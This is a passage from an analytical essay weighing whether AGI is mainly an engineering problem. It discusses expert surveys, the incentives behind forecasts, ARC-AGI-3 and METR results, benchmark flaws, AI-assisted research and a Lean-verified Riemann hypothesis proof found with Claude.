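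Memory is a harder case. A harness can save notes and supply them the next time the model works on a similar task. Patel doubts that this is enough, and compares it to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. Each student tries once, fails and leaves, and the teacher improves the instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions would let a beginner play well on the first attempt. Notes work better for facts and procedures, which make up a large part of office work, so the comparison may apply to fewer jobs than Patel suggests.

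Harnesses can also run many models at once. Genewein counts this among his four routes, and the Romanian summary in Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* reports his warnings that coordination becomes harder as a group grows and that false information can spread through it. Anyone who thinks only the harness is missing must therefore explain how to build parts that nobody has yet built well.

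### What a survey can show

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of the field. The panel had surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, and about 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Commentators often cite this result against the engineering claim. But people with very different beliefs could have given the same answer:

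| What a respondent might believe | Does this person accept the engineering claim? |
|---|---|
| Larger models will not be enough, but known training methods and better harnesses will | Yes |
| Known methods would work, but money or data will run out first | Yes |
| One more idea is necessary, and someone will find it within two years | No |
| Several ideas are missing, and nobody can say when they will come | No |
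| No machine can match people | No |

The answer also depends on what respondents took "current approaches" to cover. Someone who thought of larger models trained on more text could reasonably say "unlikely" while expecting a great deal from reinforcement learning. Respondents were self-selected, so the sample may not represent the field. Only a minority of them were confident in scaling alone, as was also true of language researchers in 2022.

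Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change experts' answers. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another group was asked the same about every occupation, and their combined forecast put the 50 percent mark at 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

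### Expectations and interests

Sociologists who study expectations say that a forecast can change its own chances of coming true. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente described a common cycle in which researchers promise that a technology is possible and funders pay them to develop it. The promise then becomes a target, and competitors who doubt it fear being left behind. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, is a standard example because chip companies used it to plan their research.

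The history of OpenAI fits this pattern in part. Altman told Y Combinator that OpenAI's founders held an almost religious belief that larger networks would keep improving. They held it years before anyone had measured how predictably larger networks improve. The belief attracted money and talent, which OpenAI used to build larger networks, and their results supported the belief. Such a cycle can overcome an obstacle that only requires more effort. If an idea is missing, the cycle can fund more people to look for it but cannot ensure that they find it.

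People also tend to state forecasts with more certainty as they pass them on. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied missile guidance, found that the people who build a technology are often less certain about it than those who manage or promote it. Certainty increases in a similar way from Brown's remark about unsolved research problems to Altman's "known unknowns" to Robb's "purely". Douglas is an exception, because he works on the models himself and is confident about continual learning.

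AGI may also be a poor goal for research. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who use it often want different things. They also warned that appealing to generality lets developers postpone deciding what a system is for. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called AGI "a sci-fi marketing ploy" in a comment quoted by Futurism. Marcus suggests that AGI may be the wrong goal for now, and prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. These arguments concern what people should build, so they could all be correct even if AGI were only an engineering problem.

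Both sides have something to gain from their answers. Project Flux notes that investors valued OpenAI at 157 billion dollars in October 2024 and that it was a partner in Stargate, a 500-billion-dollar plan for data centres. Such sums are easier to raise for a known plan than for an open question. But AMI Labs, Oak Lab and Safe Superintelligence can attract investors only if the large laboratories are missing something. Academics who cannot afford the largest models would also benefit if ideas mattered more than hardware, and Marcus has a long public record of predictions to defend.

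These interests do not show that anyone is wrong, nor do they explain the statements very well. Altman needed investors in 2023 as much as in 2025, yet he said in 2023 that a breakthrough was missing. That remark deserves some extra weight because it went against his interests. So does Zahavy's argument, because his employer sells language models.

### Premises that usually go unargued

The optimists generally assume that they know all the important problems. Altman implies this when he speaks of "known unknowns" and a lit path, but little in the field's history supports it. Cyc's builders had been entering statements for years before they found out that they needed contexts.

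Altman also assumes that medium-sized breakthroughs will arrive quickly because none of them is large, but the timing also depends on how many are needed. If AGI needs five independent discoveries and each has an 80 percent chance of coming within three years, the chance of getting all five in that time is about 33 percent. With ten, it is about 11 percent. Altman has not said how many he has in mind. Some optimists add that AI systems will make the discoveries themselves, which assumes that research does not require the abilities these systems still lack.

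People learn from less experience than machines do, but a system that needs a thousand times as much may still become competent if someone can supply it. Many sceptics instead assume that a machine must learn as people do. They also tend to assume that a fault which has lasted through several generations of models will last through the next, but that depends on whether the fault has been shrinking. Repeated measurements of the fault are therefore more useful evidence than a list of examples.

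The two sides also often define AGI differently. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI already existed. He meant an AI agent that could create an app worth a billion dollars, if only briefly, and he put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia at zero. Brockman means an AI that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, and Hassabis means one that can do everything a human brain can. An AI that lacks some human ability may therefore meet Huang's definition but not Hassabis's.

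## 2025 to 2026: results that tested the claimed obstacles

One critic of AGI forecasts published a list of six problems that researchers would have to solve before reaching AGI: hierarchical planning (breaking a task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The critic wrote that language models had made no progress on any of them. By late 2026, new test results provided evidence on most of the six, though more on some than others.

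### Games without instructions

François Chollet proposed in 2019 measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, because a program can excel at one task, such as Go, after enormous practice and still be unable to learn others. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition excludes a machine that matches human competence but needs a thousand times as much practice.

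In Chollet's original test, ARC-AGI-1, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unknown change, and must apply the same change to a new grid. Scores stayed below 20 percent until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Scores rose when developers let systems adapt to each puzzle, by training further on its examples or by reasoning at length before answering. Larger models alone had not been enough. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models without this extended reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

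Later successes on these puzzles are harder to interpret. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which it had not been given. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles.

Its next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 simple games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, and made the private games deliberately unlike the public ones.

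Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The often-quoted statement that humans solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solve each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

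The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating people. Twice as many actions earn 25 percent, and ten times as many earn 1 percent. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights run from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. A machine that matched people on three levels and then got stuck would score 1/15 + 2/15 + 3/15 = 40 percent. If it took twice as many actions on each of the three, it would score 10 percent.

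At the release in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. A model could get that score by finishing only the easy first level of every five-level game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as a person.

### The same model with a better memory

In July, OpenAI's engineers investigated why their model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent. The foundation's standard harness showed the model its past moves and brief notes but deleted its private reasoning after every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn.

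The engineers turned on two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products. One keeps the earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text as before.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores on 55 private games, with the rounded cost of each run:

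| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's context management | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's memory and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, because the harnesses differ. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 percent to Astra's 62.7 percent, so the model also improved a great deal.

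The gap between the two harnesses supports the engineering claim. Sol and Astra had looked much weaker than they were because of how the surrounding software handled their memory, and fixing this required no new discovery. The settings also contain no knowledge of the games, unlike an earlier harness built around a few public games. That harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

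Astra also learned quickly. With OpenAI's context management, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. Landgrebe and Smith, who distrust existing benchmarks, want machines tested on hidden, unfamiliar questions, which the private games closely resemble.

But the score counts only moves in the game, not computation or what a model learned in training. The 99.9 percent run cost about $342 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize had warned that training on similar games could inflate scores, and its analysis does not establish whether Astra had done so. It also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

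### Long tasks and rare mistakes

The best evidence on planning comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though it later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A model can hardly finish a task of that length without dividing it into parts, so the claim of no progress on hierarchical planning is hard to defend. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the results don't show whether there is a limit to the length of task models can complete.

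Success half the time is far short of the 99.999 percent accuracy that the critic wrote some jobs require. If a model makes no mistakes in n independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. Confirming 99.999 percent accuracy at that level would therefore take about 300,000 attempts without a mistake.

Most benchmarks are much too small for that. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when the set appeared in July 2025, according to QbitAI, and OpenAI reports 98 percent for Astra. But the current version has only 43 problems, so even a system with a perfect score could fail on almost 7 percent of similar problems.

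Some apparent model failures are caused by errors in the tests. Epoch released the current version of FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. The Decoder reported on a similar OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. Of the 138 problems audited, all of which models often failed, at least 59.4 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The audit also found that models had seen some problems during training. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, a score that stops rising just below 100 percent is poor evidence of a lasting weakness.

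### What remains of the list

The strongest evidence on generalization comes from ARC-AGI-3. The critic had pointed out that DeepMind's MuZero could learn 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th. Astra finished almost all of ARC-AGI-3's 55 private games, each with its own rules. The result covers only one format, but it contradicts the claim that language models had made no progress on this problem.

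How data-efficient a model appears depends on whether its earlier training is counted. The critic's example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It learned from 971,000 human games, or about 18.5 years of continuous play if each game lasted ten minutes, and then from the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself. Astra needed less practice than people did in each new game, but it had already received far more training than any person could get through in a lifetime. A developer pays for that training once and can then use the model for many tasks, so the inefficiency matters less for building AGI than for explaining how people learn.

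The evidence on continual learning is partial. Astra kept notes from turn to turn in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording positions, rules and unfinished plans. This worked for games that most people finish in minutes, but nobody tested whether Astra would get better at a job over several months. There is still no public evidence of a model that keeps learning on the job without forgetting.

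The evidence is weakest for learning from video. The critic argued that text comes in convenient units, such as words, but video does not, and that predicting every pixel leads to a combinatorial explosion. ARC-AGI-3's design avoids this problem, because its small grids stay still until the player moves. The short robot tasks that Meta's V-JEPA 2 performed are more relevant, but they fall far short of learning about the world by watching it.

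### Whether computing power can find missing ideas

The newest argument for the engineering claim accepts that ideas may be missing, but treats finding them as a matter of spending:

1. AI systems can do research.
2. A laboratory with more computing power can run more of them for longer.
3. Research is how people find missing concepts.
4. So a laboratory can find the missing concepts by buying more computing power.

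If this is right, a conceptual obstacle becomes a shortage of resources. People must first invent a machine that can invent, which is why the critic dismissed the idea as impossible, but they may already have invented one.

The companies' own figures give some support to the first step. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The September estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

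Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling of its pace. One possible reason is that eliminating a quarter of a project's working time would make it finish only 1/0.75 = 1.33 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require eliminating half the working time, and people would still have to supervise and check the results.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

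Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside check, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which they gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few for a general conclusion, but they fit the companies' descriptions of machines carrying out research that people define and judge.

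The argument also assumes that a laboratory can recognise the right idea when a system proposes it. A laboratory can test a new training method by trying it, but large trials are expensive and someone has to decide what counts as success. Without a good test, more computing power may only produce more proposals for people to read.

### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics suits this approach best because a computer can check a proof. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can deviate from its expected pattern. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stated that nobody, human or machine, had brought the problem closer to a solution that week. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

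Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs in a form that software can check. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. It cannot tell whether the theorem at the end is the one that mathematicians had in mind, so the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, checked four things. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces their statement:

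- Experts had already vetted the library's wording of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that wording.
- Several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The Lean communities declared on 21 November that they had full confidence in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still lists the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

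Other announcements had less support. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describe several of them:

| Claim | Announced by | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | Verified, both statement and proof |
| Generalised version, for a family called Dirichlet L-functions | Alpöge, with Claude | Passed Sutherland's checks; wider versions remain open |
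| The Navier–Stokes equations allow a calm fluid to reach infinite speed with no outside push | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Unverified; the proof depends on a numerical certificate that the two had not released |
| VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Proofs passed Lean; for Anthropic's, only AI readers had judged whether the formal statement is the right one |
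| A quantum theory of gravity | Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, with GPT-6 Astra | Unverified and disputed; a physics proposal that no proof checker can confirm |

OpenAI had also released hundreds of mathematical results in October. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, checked that the formal proofs among them were internally consistent, though he says he understood none of them. This check is useful but does not establish that each proof matches the claim in its accompanying paper.

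Mathematicians do not yet know whether the Riemann proof contains new concepts. Many had assumed that a proof would need new theories. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many things people had already toyed with. At first glance, he thought the Riemann proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, said "we just don't know what the proof is".

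Alpöge and Claude both contributed to the proof. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude supplied key steps, including some in which Alpöge admits he is not yet expert. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former doctoral supervisor, Brian Conrad, found it credible and without major gaps. If Masullo's approach holds up, a person could also have solved the problem without AI.

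De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must give people insight, so code that nobody understands does not qualify. This is a serious objection to treating the result as a contribution to mathematical understanding. It matters less for judging Claude's ability, because finding a valid chain of reasoning is an achievement even if the explanation comes later. VentureBeat reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have already rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

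### Ideas or resources

These results greatly weaken the claim that language models cannot handle unfamiliar problems or long tasks. Reliability has improved most where software can check the answer. Learning on the job and learning from video remain open problems, though nobody has proved that either is impossible. The results do not affect the mathematical obstacles from earlier decades, because proving one famous conjecture does not provide a procedure for settling every conjecture.

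Resources alone do not explain these results. Larger models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years, until developers found ways for a system to adapt to each puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory settings, an ordinary engineering change, made a large difference. The improvement from Sol to Astra is harder to classify, because OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research as well as large-scale training and does not separate their effects.

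The Riemann proof is the best evidence so far that computing power can help find ideas that people lack, but it came from a field with an exact test of success. Deutsch complained that nobody can write such a test for a new explanation. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied faced a similar difficulty, because running the experiments was not enough to produce research that the original authors would accept.
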